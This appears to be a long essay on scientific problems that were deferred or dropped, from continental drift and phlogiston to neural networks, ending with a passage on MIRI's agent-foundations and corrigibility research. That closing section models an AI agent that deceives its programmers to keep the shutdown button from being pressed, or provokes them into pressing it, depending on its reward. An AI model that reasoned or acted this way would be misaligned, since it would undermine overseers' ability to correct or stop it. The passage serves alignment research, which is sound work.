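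The missing mechanism probably still mattered to some people. Reginald Daly of Harvard, the strongest American defender of continental drift, wrote in 1926 that geologists were justified in holding back until somebody found a force that could move continents. He then proposed his own explanation, that the continents slide downhill.

The lack of a known mechanism was a poor reason to shelve the evidence for continental drift. Geologists can study rocks and fossils to find out whether Africa and South America were once joined, without knowing what pushed them apart. They had already accepted a similar conclusion about the Alps. Willem van der Gracht, who convened a symposium on drift in New York in 1926, reminded his colleagues that geologists of his student days had denied that enormous sheets of rock could slide over one another. Fieldwork had since proved that they did, although how they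 did it was still almost as poorly understood as before.

*American Intransigence* (2007) disputes two views common among historians, that this symposium turned American geologists against Wegener and that its papers justified the rejection. It points out that Americans had discussed drift extensively before 1926.

Dismissing drift also made its cause harder to find. Wegener remarked in 1929 that nobody could blame a theoretician for hesitating to explain a law whose validity was in dispute. If sceptics won't accept drift until they have a cause, and theorists won't look for a cause until others accept drift, both groups can wait indefinitely. Holmes and a few others looked for a cause anyway. In the United States, Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis settled the argument for a time in 1933 by proposing narrow land bridges that had risen and then sunk. The only evidence for most of these bridges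 was the fossils they were supposed to explain. In 1937 the South African geologist Alexander du Toit published a thorough survey of the evidence for drift, but it had little effect in the United States.

New instruments and data reopened the question in the 1950s. Some rocks preserve the direction of the Earth's magnetic field from when they formed. British geophysicists used this record to show that either the magnetic poles or the continents had moved, and comparisons between continents increasingly suggested that the continents had. In 1962 Harry Hess revived Holmes's currents and proposed that they pull the sea floor apart at mid-ocean ridges, where new crust forms. A year later Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews, and independently Lawrence Morley, worked out how to test this. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, so a spreading sea floor should carry parallel stripes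 of normal and reversed magnetism. The United States Navy's research office had already paid for large magnetic surveys for military purposes, and by 1966 the data had confirmed the stripes.

Geologists took 54 years to accept Wegener's theory. The astronomical proof he asked for in 1912 played no part in persuading them, because plates move only three to ten centimetres a year, far too little for the astronomers of his day to detect. Surveyors first measured the movement directly in the 1980s, long after geologists had accepted the theory.

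Oreskes (2011), in *Plate tectonics*, argues that the time was ripe for drift in the 1920s, though some people say otherwise. Radioactivity had undermined the old theory of a cooling, shrinking Earth, and geologists knew they needed a new one. In 1921 Daly was already complaining of a "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building". Wegener's own remark about ripeness is more defensible because he meant only the causes of drift. Nobody had yet surveyed the sea floor where much of the evidence about those causes lay.

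### How genes build a body

Thomas Hunt Morgan began as an embryologist and published a book on the development of the frog's egg in 1897, but he became famous for his work on heredity. From 1910, he and his students at Columbia University bred fruit flies and worked out how traits pass from parents to offspring. They counted how often two traits stayed together from one generation to the next. Traits that rarely separated had to have genes close together on a chromosome, so by 1913 his student Alfred Sturtevant could draw the first genetic map, which showed six genes. They didn't need to know how a gene makes an eye red or white to do this work.

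Biologists had often used "heredity" to mean both how traits are passed on and how they form in each new body. Morgan separated the two. In *The Theory of the Gene* (1926) he wrote that between the genes and the visible characters "lies the whole field of embryonic development", and that his theory did not cover how genes lead to characters. He did not dismiss development, but argued that geneticists could explain the sorting of characters without it, at least for the present.

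A year later, the embryologist Frank Lillie described the gap more exactly than Morgan had. As far as anyone could tell, every cell in an embryo had the same genes, yet some cells became muscle and others became nerve. Lillie said that geneticists who wanted to explain development would have to show how unchanging genes could direct orderly change. In *Embryology and Genetics* (1934), Morgan suggested that different parts of the egg might activate different genes, but he had no way of testing this. The geneticist Boris Ephrussi complained that the book did not connect its two subjects.

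François Jacob and Jacques Monod supplied much of the missing idea in 1961, when they explained how bacteria switch genes on and off. Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus later studied the problem in Morgan's flies. They gave flies a chemical that causes mutations, bred thousands of families, and examined the larvae for defects in the body plan. In 1980 they reported 15 genes that control how the larva divides into segments. Over the next decade, molecular biologists isolated many such genes, saw where each was active in the embryo, and found close relatives of some of them in mice and people. Biologists now have an answer to Lillie, though they still can't predict in general how a body will form from its genes.

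The segment genes were found 54 years after Morgan's book, though perhaps it need not have taken so long. The 1980 search relied mostly on breeding, microscopes and patience, and Calvin Bridges, another of Morgan's students, had already found a mutant fly in 1915 with part of one body segment transformed into another. Modern molecular methods were essential for learning what the genes did, but less clearly needed for finding them.

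Some historians think the split badly harmed embryology. Jan Sapp argues in *Beyond the Gene* (1987) that it helped geneticists in a struggle for authority. Once "heredity" meant the transmission of genes in the nucleus, biologists who studied the rest of the cell seemed to be working on something else. The morphogenetic field, a region of the embryo whose cells together form a structure such as a limb, had been a central concept of embryology. According to Scott Gilbert, John Opitz and Rudolf Raff in *Resynthesizing Evolutionary and Developmental Biology* (1996), biologists largely stopped using the concept as genetics rose, although no experiment had refuted it, and took it up again only when molecular work pointed back to it.

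Morgan's defenders can reply that genetics succeeded because of his restraint. In the nineteenth century, August Weismann and others had tried to explain heredity and development with a single theory, and produced much speculation that nobody could test. The defenders seem right about genetics, but their reply doesn't show that embryologists had to lose standing and students in the meantime. Morgan claimed only that geneticists could leave development for later. He had not argued that it was a secondary subject, though some people went on to treat it as one.

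### The origin of life

Charles Darwin, in *To J. D. Hooker [29 March 1863]*, set aside a much larger problem when he told his friend, the botanist Joseph Hooker, that "it is mere rubbish thinking, at present, of origin of life", and that one might as well think of the origin of matter. He was annoyed by a magazine review, which had criticised his account of how life began, according to the editors' note to *From J. D. Hooker [28 March 1863]*. He also regretted having used the biblical language of creation in print when he meant only that life had appeared by some unknown process.

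Darwin had good grounds for waiting. Chemists could make a few of the substances found in living things, and Louis Pasteur had recently shown that microbes do not appear in boiled broth protected from dust in the air. But nobody knew what proteins were made of in any detail, what the early atmosphere contained, or that nucleic acids existed.

The words "at present" make his remark a deferral, though he did not keep to it strictly. In 1871 he wrote to Hooker again and imagined a protein forming in a "warm little pond" that contained ammonia and phosphoric salts.

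Alexander Oparin and J. B. S. Haldane revived the question in the 1920s, when they separately argued that organic compounds could have accumulated on the early Earth because its atmosphere lacked oxygen. In 1953 Stanley Miller, a graduate student working with Harold Urey in Chicago, tested a version of this idea. He sealed water, methane, ammonia and hydrogen in glass vessels, boiled the water, and passed sparks through the gases for a week. He then used paper chromatography, a method of separating chemicals that was only about ten years old, to find amino acids, the components of proteins.

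That was 90 years after Darwin's letter, and the problem is still open. Amino acids are a long way from a living cell, and many geochemists doubt that the early atmosphere contained so much hydrogen and methane. Miller's experiment ended the deferral by showing researchers how to work on the problem in a laboratory, but it did not come close to solving it.

Darwin's comparison of the origin of life to the origin of matter has not held up well either. During the twentieth century, physicists worked out in some detail how the chemical elements formed in the early universe and in stars. They still can't explain why there is more matter than antimatter, but they have made more progress on the origin of matter, his example of a hopeless question, than biologists have made on the origin of life.

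### How the six questions fare

The table gives the answers as they stood while each problem was waiting.

| Question | Fermat's theorem | Cause of drift | Development | Origin of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Missing tool named? | Partly: Wiles knew why the old methods failed, but not what would replace them | Partly: Wegener knew that his forces were too weak | Yes, by Lillie | No |
| 2. Anyone building it? | Yes, for other reasons | Yes, mostly for other reasons | Yes, but mainly in work on bacteria | Chemists in general, not for this purpose |
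| 3. Return condition? | No | Only for drift itself, not for its cause | No | No |
| 4. Problem on record at full strength? | Yes, in one line | Yes, though few Americans took it seriously | Yes, in Morgan's own book | Yes, but in a private letter |
| 5. Interim work relevant? | Yes, by luck | Yes, especially work on magnetism | Yes: the methods and many of the mutants | Somewhat, through biochemistry |
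| 6. Affordable wait? | Yes | Yes | Yes for the public, less so for embryologists | Yes |

The third question fits Wiles's case worst. He named no return condition in advance, and probably couldn't have, since nobody foresaw Frey's curve. Yet his deferral succeeded about as well as a deferral can, so a return condition can't be necessary for a problem that has no deadline. If Wiles had missed that conversation in 1986 and heard the news a year later, the worst likely result was that somebody else would have proved the theorem. Researchers with a deadline can't rely on hearing such news from a friend in time.

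A return condition can also fail to help. Wegener sensibly named astronomical measurements of continental drift, but the evidence that persuaded geologists, including magnetic stripes on the seafloor, was of an entirely different kind. If geologists had agreed in 1912 to ignore drift until astronomers detected it, they would have ignored the stripes as well.

A good answer to the first question, why present tools fail, can also help researchers recognize when to return to a problem. Wiles had put Fermat aside because every available method was old and wasn't getting to the root of the problem, so a new kind of method was an obvious reason to look again. Geneticists could tell from Lillie's objection what sort of discovery to watch for, even though he didn't present it as a reason to return. Darwin's dismissal contained no such clue. An explanation of why present tools fail may be more useful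 than a specific trigger when nobody can guess where the new tool will come from.

The second row is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to plan, because in each case the people waiting benefited from tools that others had built for their own purposes. Number theorists wanted the modularity conjecture for its own sake, the navy wanted maps of the sea floor, and Jacob and Monod were studying how bacteria digest sugar.

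### The deferrals that history leaves out

These four cases are famous, which makes them a poor sample. Because Wiles later proved Fermat's Last Theorem, people remember that he once put it aside. Other mathematicians surely put it aside for equally good reasons and never went back, but nobody interviews them about it.

A hypothetical example shows how much selective reporting can distort the record. Suppose scientists defer 100 important problems and eventually solve 20 of them. If historians write about 18 of the 20 successes but only 8 of the 80 failures, 69% of the problems they describe will have been solved, compared with 20% of all the deferred problems.

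The same selection affects judgements about what made a deferral work. In three of the four cases here, the crucial tool came from outside, but this is weak evidence that such tools usually arrive, because a problem that never got one would be unlikely to make the list. The origin of life is a partial exception, since it is well known and unsolved, though it is probably famous partly because of Darwin and Miller's spark-discharge experiment.

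But the famous cases may also understate how often ordinary deferrals succeed. Researchers often postpone a small problem until a better microscope arrives and solve it the following year, and nobody writes a history of it. The record is worst for problems that a new paradigm removed or hid, because nobody was left waiting for a solution.

The obvious remedy is to start from lists that people made before they knew the outcome. In 1900 David Hilbert published a list of 23 unsolved mathematical problems. He believed that somebody would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, within his lifetime, and that nobody would solve the seventh problem so soon. Alexander Gelfond solved the seventh in 1934, while Hilbert was still alive, but the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved when Hilbert died. Wiles was not surprised when Raussen put this example to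 him. Earlier in the interview he had said that mathematicians can never be quite sure whether a problem is accessible in their own time, and that anyone with a reliable sense of this would already be a long way towards a solution.

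## Problems lost, dissolved or suppressed when a paradigm changed

When scientists change their paradigm, they also change what they ask and what they accept as an answer. This makes their problems less stable than Fermat's equation, which meant the same thing to Andrew Wiles in 1994 as it had to Fermat in 1637. Scientists may lose an explanation that their predecessors had, or find that an old question no longer makes sense. They may also treat an open question as closed, give up on a method that would have worked, or pass a test without settling the question it was meant to answer.

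### Why metals are alike

Most eighteenth-century chemists believed that anything that burns contains phlogiston, a substance that escapes during burning. Georg Ernst Stahl applied the idea to metals. A metal heated in air crumbles into a powder called a calx, and heating the calx with charcoal turns it back into metal. Stahl concluded that a metal is a calx combined with phlogiston, and that the metal loses its phlogiston when heated in air and regains it from the phlogiston-rich charcoal.

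The phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another. The ores of iron, copper and lead look different, but the metals all shine and can be hammered into shape. Stahl's followers attributed these common properties to phlogiston, which they believed all metals contained. As Chang explains in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, they thought of phlogiston as a "principle", a substance that gives its characteristic properties to whatever it combines with.

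Antoine Lavoisier reversed the phlogiston account. A calx weighs more than the metal it came from, so he concluded that the metal had absorbed something from the air, which he named oxygen. He classed metals as elements in his 1789 textbook. But if iron, copper and lead are separate elements with no common ingredient, their composition no longer explains why they are alike.

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Thomas Kuhn wrote that Lavoisier's reform ended "by depriving chemistry of some actual and much potential explanatory power". Philosophers now call this a Kuhn loss, a question that the old paradigm could answer but its successor, at first, cannot. Kuhn added that chemists changed their standards to fit. For much of the nineteenth century, they did not fault a chemical theory for failing to explain the qualities of substances.

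Physics later supplied an answer. J. J. Thomson identified the electron in 1897, and in 1900 Paul Drude proposed that some electrons in a metal move freely through it instead of staying with one atom. Physicists corrected the details with quantum mechanics in the late 1920s. Free electrons carry electricity and heat, and they reflect light, which makes metals shine. They also hold the atoms together when a hammer blow makes the atoms slide past one another, so the metal bends instead of shattering as a salt crystal would.

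So metals do have something in common, as Stahl's followers supposed. The forum essay *lost in innovation the case of phlogiston* says this confirms a key prediction of phlogiston chemistry. That is generous, since the theory would not have helped anyone find an electron. The essay also quotes the chemist Gilbert Lewis, who wrote in 1926 that the phlogiston chemists had a sound idea but went wrong by adding an imaginary substance to it.

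Philosophers disagree about whether anything was really lost. Veli Verronen objected in 1992 that phlogiston theory may never have been a paradigm, in which case its replacement was not a paradigm change. Vihalemm (2000), in *The Kuhn-loss Thesis and the Case of Phlogiston Theory*, replies that phlogiston theory was the first paradigm in chemistry, but that Lavoisier's chemistry preserved all its real achievements. On this view, chemists lost only the old notion of principles, a remnant of pre-scientific philosophy.

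Vihalemm's criticism of the phlogiston explanation is persuasive, because "metals all contain the thing that makes them metallic" is hardly more informative than the question. But the resemblance among metals still needed explaining. If the old explanation was empty, chemists in 1789 had an open problem, and after Lavoisier they had less reason to think chemistry had to solve it.

Chang challenges the history behind the example, which historians often describe as a sudden and almost unanimous conversion to Lavoisier's theory. He lists 24 chemists and natural philosophers who held out, sought a compromise or attacked Lavoisier on new grounds. They had some good reasons. For example, Lavoisier thought the heat of a fire came out of oxygen gas, but gunpowder burns well without the gas because its oxygen is bound in a solid. If Chang is right that chemists gave up phlogiston only slowly and in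 part, they lost its explanations in the same way.

Chang concludes more generally that science progresses better when people maintain several incompatible systems in the same field, a claim that Kusch (2015) examines in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*. Klein (2014) disputes one of Chang's premises, arguing that the phlogiston systems and Lavoisier's did not belong to separate traditions. If she is right, the Chemical Revolution is a weaker example of a Kuhn loss than Kuhn believed, because a Kuhn loss requires two separate paradigms.

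### The Earth's speed through the aether

The Earth moves round the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, so if light waves travel through an aether, the Earth should meet an aether wind. Nineteenth-century physicists wanted to measure that wind.

In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light in two, sent the halves out and back along perpendicular paths, and recombined them to form a pattern of bright and dark fringes. If the aether blows at speed v along a path of length L, and light travels at speed c, the round trip along the wind takes (2L/c)/(1 − v²/c²). Across the wind it takes (2L/c)/√(1 − v²/c²), which is slightly less. The difference is equivalent to an extra distance of about Lv²/c². Turning the apparatus through a right angle swaps the two paths and doubles the effect.

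Michelson and Morley used mirrors to fit a light path of 11 metres, or about 20 million wavelengths, into a small space. With v²/c² at one part in 100 million, the fringes should have moved by 2 × 20,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000, or 0.4 of a fringe. The shift they saw was less than a twentieth of that.

This was strong evidence against an aether that stays at rest while the Earth moves freely through it, but it did not rule out an aether altogether. Michelson favoured the explanation that the Earth drags the nearby aether along with it. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz separately suggested that objects shrink in the direction of their motion by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), just enough to make the aether wind undetectable. By 1905 Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had a theory that included an aether and agreed with every measurement anyone could make.

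In 1905 Albert Einstein started from two principles, that the laws of physics are the same for everyone in steady motion and that everyone measures the same speed of light. Michelson and Morley's result follows from these principles, without a special assumption that objects shrink as they move through the aether. Einstein called the aether "superfluous", and once physicists agreed, they no longer had reason to try to measure the Earth's speed through it.

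No experiment forced physicists to agree about the aether. Lorentz believed in it until he died in 1928. Dayton Miller, who had worked with Morley, repeated the Michelson-Morley experiment on a mountain in California in the 1920s and announced an aether wind of about 10 kilometres a second. Physicists took him seriously enough to make him president of the American Physical Society, but others with more sensitive instruments found no wind. In 1955 Robert Shankland and colleagues traced most of Miller's result to small temperature differences.

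### Questions about the meaning of quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probability of a result. In 1935 Einstein and two colleagues argued that the theory must therefore be incomplete. They considered two particles that have interacted and moved far apart. An experimenter who measures one can predict the result of the same measurement on the other, so it seems that the second result was already fixed. Physicists use the term "hidden variables" for properties that are missing from the theory and would determine such results.

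Most physicists regarded the matter as closed. Niels Bohr had replied to Einstein, and John von Neumann had published a proof in 1932 that hidden variables were impossible. But the proof rested on an unjustified assumption. The mathematician and philosopher Grete Hermann pointed this out in 1935, to almost no effect. In 1952 David Bohm published a working theory with hidden variables, which the proof was supposed to have ruled out.

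John Bell, a physicist at the European laboratory CERN, found in 1964 that an experiment could test a large class of such theories. John Clauser and three colleagues put his result into a more practical form in 1969, and the reasoning is short. Suppose two photons (particles of light) fly apart, and each already carries an answer, +1 or −1, to any polarisation test. Call the first photon's answers to two possible tests A and A′, and the second photon's answers B and B′. Suppose also that testing one photon does not affect the other. Now consider

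A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′).

B and B′ are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is zero and the other is +2 or −2. The whole expression is therefore always +2 or −2, and its average over many pairs must lie between −2 and +2. For certain test angles, quantum mechanics predicts 2√2, or about 2.83.

Stuart Freedman and Clauser ran the first such test at Berkeley in 1972. They used calcium atoms that emit photons in pairs and collected data for about 200 hours. Their results broke a slightly different form of the limit by about six standard deviations and agreed with quantum mechanics.

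Clauser did not benefit much at the time. He failed to get a permanent university post and went to work on plasma physics at a government laboratory, as the historian David Kaiser describes in *How the Hippies Saved Physics* (2011). Many of his colleagues did not think he had been doing physics. In *Philosophy Enters the Optics Laboratory*, Freire (2006) finds that physicists were slow both to recognise that Bell's theorem had experimental consequences and to value them. Many had classed such work as philosophy, but the subject was becoming respectable by 1982, when Alain Aspect published better tests. Freire argues that this change required a new attitude among physicists to the foundations of their subject, as well as good theory and good instruments.

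Kaiser traces part of that attitude to teaching. American physics classes grew much larger after the Second World War, and their lecturers set more calculations and spent less time on what the theory meant. In the early 1970s the editor of the *Physical Review*, the leading American journal, discouraged papers on foundations unless they offered new experimental predictions. Some of the discussion moved to an informal newsletter.

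It also continued in a group that met at Berkeley from 1975 and included Clauser and several physicists without regular jobs. One of them, Nick Herbert, designed a device for sending signals faster than light. The device couldn't work, but other physicists, in finding out why, proved that nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. Quantum cryptography now depends on that theorem.

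Clauser shared the Nobel Prize with Aspect and Anton Zeilinger in 2022, fifty years after his experiment. Physicists still disagree about what happens during a measurement, so he and his successors settled only part of what Einstein had asked.

Physicists who ignored the question could say they were inventing the transistor and the laser instead. Before 1964 they also had a fair excuse, because nobody knew how to test any answer, and by Hamming's standard a problem is not important unless there is a way to attack it. Bell showed that year how to test some answers, but physicists who worked on the question still faced career penalties for years afterwards.

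### Neural networks after *Perceptrons*

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, built in the late 1950s, was an early neural network that learned to classify things. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights after mistakes.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT examined the limits of such machines in *Perceptrons* (1969). In a well-known example, the machine must output "yes" only when exactly one of two inputs is on. When neither is on, the total is 0 and the answer should be "no", so the threshold t cannot be below 0. Each input alone must produce a "yes", so both weights must be greater than t. Their sum is then also greater than t, so whatever the weights, the machine wrongly outputs "yes" when both inputs are on.

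A second layer removes the difficulty. One unit can detect "at least one", another can detect "both", and a third can turn on when the first is on and the second is off. Rosenblatt's supporters knew this, but they lacked an efficient way to train the inner units because they couldn't tell which inner weights had caused a wrong output.

Olazaran (1991) interviewed many of the people involved in early neural network research for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* and found that most had left the field before Minsky and Papert's book appeared. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford was applying its methods to antennas and telephone systems, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute had turned to robotics when its money ran out in 1966. Olazaran concludes that the usual story, in which Minsky and Papert proved neural networks were hopeless and researchers gave up, simplifies what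 happened.

Rosenblatt continued his work, but his main sponsor, the Office of Naval Research, typically had only $40,000 or $50,000 to give. The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, could spend millions, but it preferred symbolic AI, in which researchers wrote programs that manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement", not a proof, that extending perceptrons to more layers would be sterile, and they called testing that judgement an important research problem. Olazaran regards this as a hedge in case they were wrong. In his later *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), he argues that people came to read the book as a general refutation because symbolic AI had become the established approach, with its own funding and authority.

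Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, admits to some hostility and to wanting to stop sponsors from wasting money on networks. But he says more than half the book was about what perceptrons can do. He blames AI researchers' habit of looking for one mechanism that explains all intelligence, which he thinks was bound to make them treat a result about particular tasks as a verdict on the whole approach. Papert is defending himself, though the hedged passages support him.

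In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in a network's output to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Paul Werbos had described the method in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but few people were still looking for it. Papert was unimpressed by the revival, and pointed out that one network needed 2,232 rounds of training to learn the two-input task. The decisive success came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained a large network on 1.2 million photographs using two graphics processors. Its top five guesses missed the right label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry in that year's image-recognition competition.

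Spending more on neural networks in 1969 may not have been justified. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt through the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a large machine would have been pointless with the hardware of the time. Nils Nilsson, who worked at the Stanford Research Institute, says in Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* that the field declined mainly because nobody could train networks with several layers. Both are probably right, and both give good reasons to defer the work. The mistake was to treat the approach as refuted, which left few people to notice when a method for training multilayer networks appeared.

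### A common-sense test that language models passed

Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as a test of machine understanding. A typical question begins "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and asks what is too large. If "small" replaces "large", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Because the two sentences are otherwise identical, a program can't answer both correctly with a simple rule such as choosing the nearest noun. Levesque and his collaborators thought a program would need common-sense knowledge about objects and people, and several early entrants tried to write that knowledge down as rules.

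The rules worked badly. In a 2016 contest with 60 related pronoun problems, the best system scored 58%, and guessing would have scored about 50%. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first system to beat chance on Levesque's original type of question scored 57.1% in 2018. By November 2019 a language model had reached 90.1%, close to the 92% that people scored on about half of the same questions. The model had trained on a lot of ordinary text and then on similar sentences, which let AI researchers bypass the problem of writing down common sense.

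Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) deny in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that anyone had solved the underlying problem. Two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped create the test. They cite Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who found that scores fell sharply with stricter marking and corrections for clues in the questions and overlap with the training data. Models that chose the right answer often could not pick the right explanation for it. Other researchers had built WinoGrande, a much larger test of about 44,000 questions, filtered to remove easy ones, but a system soon scored 91.2% on that too.

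The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted this outcome in a 2011 email to Davis, warning that the challenge would lead to clever brute-force tricks for one narrow kind of sentence without addressing the larger problem of understanding.

A defender of language models can answer that sceptics change the test whenever a machine passes it. Kocijan and colleagues suggested that a better test might ask a system to answer questions freely about a long document, or to carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. People now use language models for both every day, often successfully, so it is harder than in 2022 to claim that the models lack common sense altogether. Sceptics can still question how reliable the models' common sense is in ordinary situations that nobody thought to test.

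They also concluded that they had been wrong to assume a machine must do a task the way people do. This helps their opponents, because if a machine can work out what pronouns refer to without human common sense, it may also manage without it in much of the work for which researchers wanted common sense.

### Telling the outcomes apart at the time

People in these fields could seldom tell what was happening to their problems. In 1784 Henry Cavendish, one of the best chemists in Europe, kept to phlogiston because he thought it explained everything "at least as well as Mr. Lavoisier's" theory. In 1800, as Chang recounts, the president of the Royal Society advised the astronomer William Herschel to avoid a term from the new French chemistry because he expected that chemistry to collapse soon.

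Lavoisier deferred a problem that turned out to have no solution. He believed that all acids contain oxygen, and when nobody could extract any from what is now called hydrochloric acid, he expected better techniques to succeed eventually. Humphry Davy later argued, correctly, that the acid contains only hydrogen and chlorine, so no technique could have extracted oxygen from it.

A few people, such as Hofstadter, guessed right. But Cavendish, Lavoisier and Miller also had serious reasons for their views and were wrong, so an expert's confidence was a poor guide. Outsiders could see some differences between the cases.

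| Problem | Could people still state it under the new paradigm? | Did the reason for dropping it cover the whole problem? | Did people who kept working on it pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why metals are alike | Yes | No: weighing showed what metals contain, not why they are alike | Some defenders of phlogiston did |
| The Earth's speed through the aether | No | Yes | No: Miller kept his standing |
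| The meaning of quantum mechanics | Yes | No: von Neumann's proof had a gap | Yes, in jobs and publications |
| Training networks with several layers | Yes | No: the proofs were mainly about one layer | Yes, in funding |
| Common sense in machines | Yes | No: the test covered only certain pronouns | Not obviously |

The third column is the most useful, because people can fill it in before they know the outcome. To do so, they compare what someone has shown with the problem that others are dropping because of it. This is similar to the first of the six questions, which is about why present tools fail. Hermann made this comparison with von Neumann's proof in 1935, and any careful reader of *Perceptrons* could have made it in 1969. The comparison is no guarantee, since von Neumann's assumption misled very able physicists for decades. The same check applies to the AI safety problems that researchers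 dropped when language models replaced the kinds of agent they had expected.

Penalties are harder to interpret. When people risk their careers by asking a question, few will try to answer it, so a long period without progress is weak evidence that the question is hopeless. But being penalized doesn't show that someone is right, since inventors of perpetual-motion machines also have trouble getting jobs and grants.

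## Agent foundations and corrigibility: theory set aside

In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, published a list of theoretical problems it wanted people to work on before anyone built a machine smarter than humans. By 2024 its priorities were politics and publicity, and two of its leading figures thought that people as they are now should not attempt such problems at all. MIRI explained each change of direction publicly, so readers can follow its reasons for deferring the work even though the outcome is still unknown.

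The institute had changed direction before. According to MIRI (2024), its founders set out in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders, decided this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment.

### The problems of 2014

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, described six research topics.

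| Topic | The question it asks |
|---|---|
| Realistic world models | How can an agent learn about a world that it is itself part of? |
| Decision theory | What would happen if a computer program did something that it is not in fact going to do? |
| Logical uncertainty | How likely is a statement that an agent could prove or disprove, but has not had time to? |
| Vingean reflection | How can an agent trust a smarter successor whose moves it can't predict? |
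| Corrigibility | How can an agent reason as if it might be dangerously flawed? |
| Value learning | How can an agent learn what people value, and notice what its examples leave unclear? |

Soares and Fallenstein argued mainly that theory has to come before practice in dangerous work, and they used chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of all possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but a programmer who understands it can judge whether a shortcut is a good approximation. Soares and Fallenstein thought that designers of general AI still lacked this kind of understanding, as Poe had.

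They also expected early smarter-than-human systems to do much of the later research, so they wanted people to concentrate on the work that couldn't safely be left to those systems. Their chief example was corrigibility, since nobody should rely on an agent with an incentive to deceive people when designing one without that incentive.

The agenda itself deferred some work. Researchers could work out in advance what problem an AI system should solve, but they had to wait until such systems existed to explain why a particular one solved it. Soares and Fallenstein also chose topics partly because progress looked possible, which is what Wentworth criticizes when he accuses researchers of streetlighting.

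Engineers built the AI systems of 2026 without any of this theory. That doesn't refute the agenda, which warned that poorly understood methods might be enough to make a machine powerful but not to make it safe.

### Betting on mathematics

Researchers made the most progress on logical uncertainty. Suppose a box contains an elaborate machine of levers and chutes that drops a ball out of one side or the other. Someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box can use ordinary probability theory, but someone who has the complete blueprint and hasn't yet worked through it can't. The theory assumes that people know every consequence of what they know, so anyone with the blueprint should already know where the ball will come out.

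Mathematicians had studied ways to assign probabilities to logical statements since the 1950s. By 2014 they had defined one attractive set of starting probabilities, but two researchers had proved that no computer program could even approximate it. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published a better approach in *Logical Induction* (2016).

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) treats probabilities as prices. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who thinks a statement is 50% likely must be willing to buy or sell its share for 50 cents. The reasoner meets the paper's criterion if, roughly, no trader who uses a reasonably fast method and risks only a limited loss can make unlimited profits from these prices.

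Suppose that each day the reasoner must price the statement that some remote digit of π is a 7, long before it can calculate that digit. About one in ten such digits is a 7. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader could sell one share a day at an average gain of five cents, and the total profit would grow without limit. The criterion therefore requires the price to settle near 10 cents, matching the sensible probability of 10%.

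*Logical Induction* also describes a program that meets the criterion. For any single trader, there are prices at which that trader would not buy or sell anything. The program combines many traders into one "supertrader", adds more of them each day, and sets prices at which the supertrader makes no trades. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program meeting the criterion learns patterns in mathematics faster than it can prove them, and comes to trust its own reasoning.

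The program is far too slow for practical use, and many of its guarantees are only that prices will eventually become good, with no limit on how long that takes. It also leaves the question about decision theory open. An agent choosing between two actions needs to know what would happen if it took each one, but nobody can settle a bet about an action the agent never takes. A trader who rightly believes the rejected action was better can't profit from this belief, so the prices may stay wrong.

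### The shutdown button

MIRI's researchers had less success with corrigibility, by their own account. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies an agent with a shutdown button as a small model of correction in general. The researchers wanted the agent to meet five conditions: it should shut down when someone presses the button, not prevent the press, not cause the press, ensure that any new agents it builds also obey the button, and otherwise do its job.

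The agent maximises expected utility, which means it scores every possible outcome, weights each score by its probability, and takes the action with the highest total. Its designers give it one scoring rule for its job and another that rewards it for shutting down after someone presses the shutdown button.

In an example with invented numbers, the agent scores 10 for doing its job undisturbed, and there is a 50% chance that its programmers will press the button. The agent can give up one point of work to deceive them, which lowers that chance to 10%, or to provoke them, which raises it to 90%. The table shows its expected score for each choice.

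| Reward for shutting down | Act normally | Prevent the press | Cause the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the reward is 2, the agent does best by deceiving people so that it can keep working. If the reward is 20, it does best by getting itself shut down, perhaps by doing something alarming. It behaves well only if the reward is between 7.75 and 10.25. If manipulation loses the agent a tenth of a point instead of a whole one, that range shrinks to between about 9.8 and 10.0. The right reward also changes with the agent's prospects. For example, an agent that wins a lottery can do more with its time, so it gains a reason to protect itself from the button.

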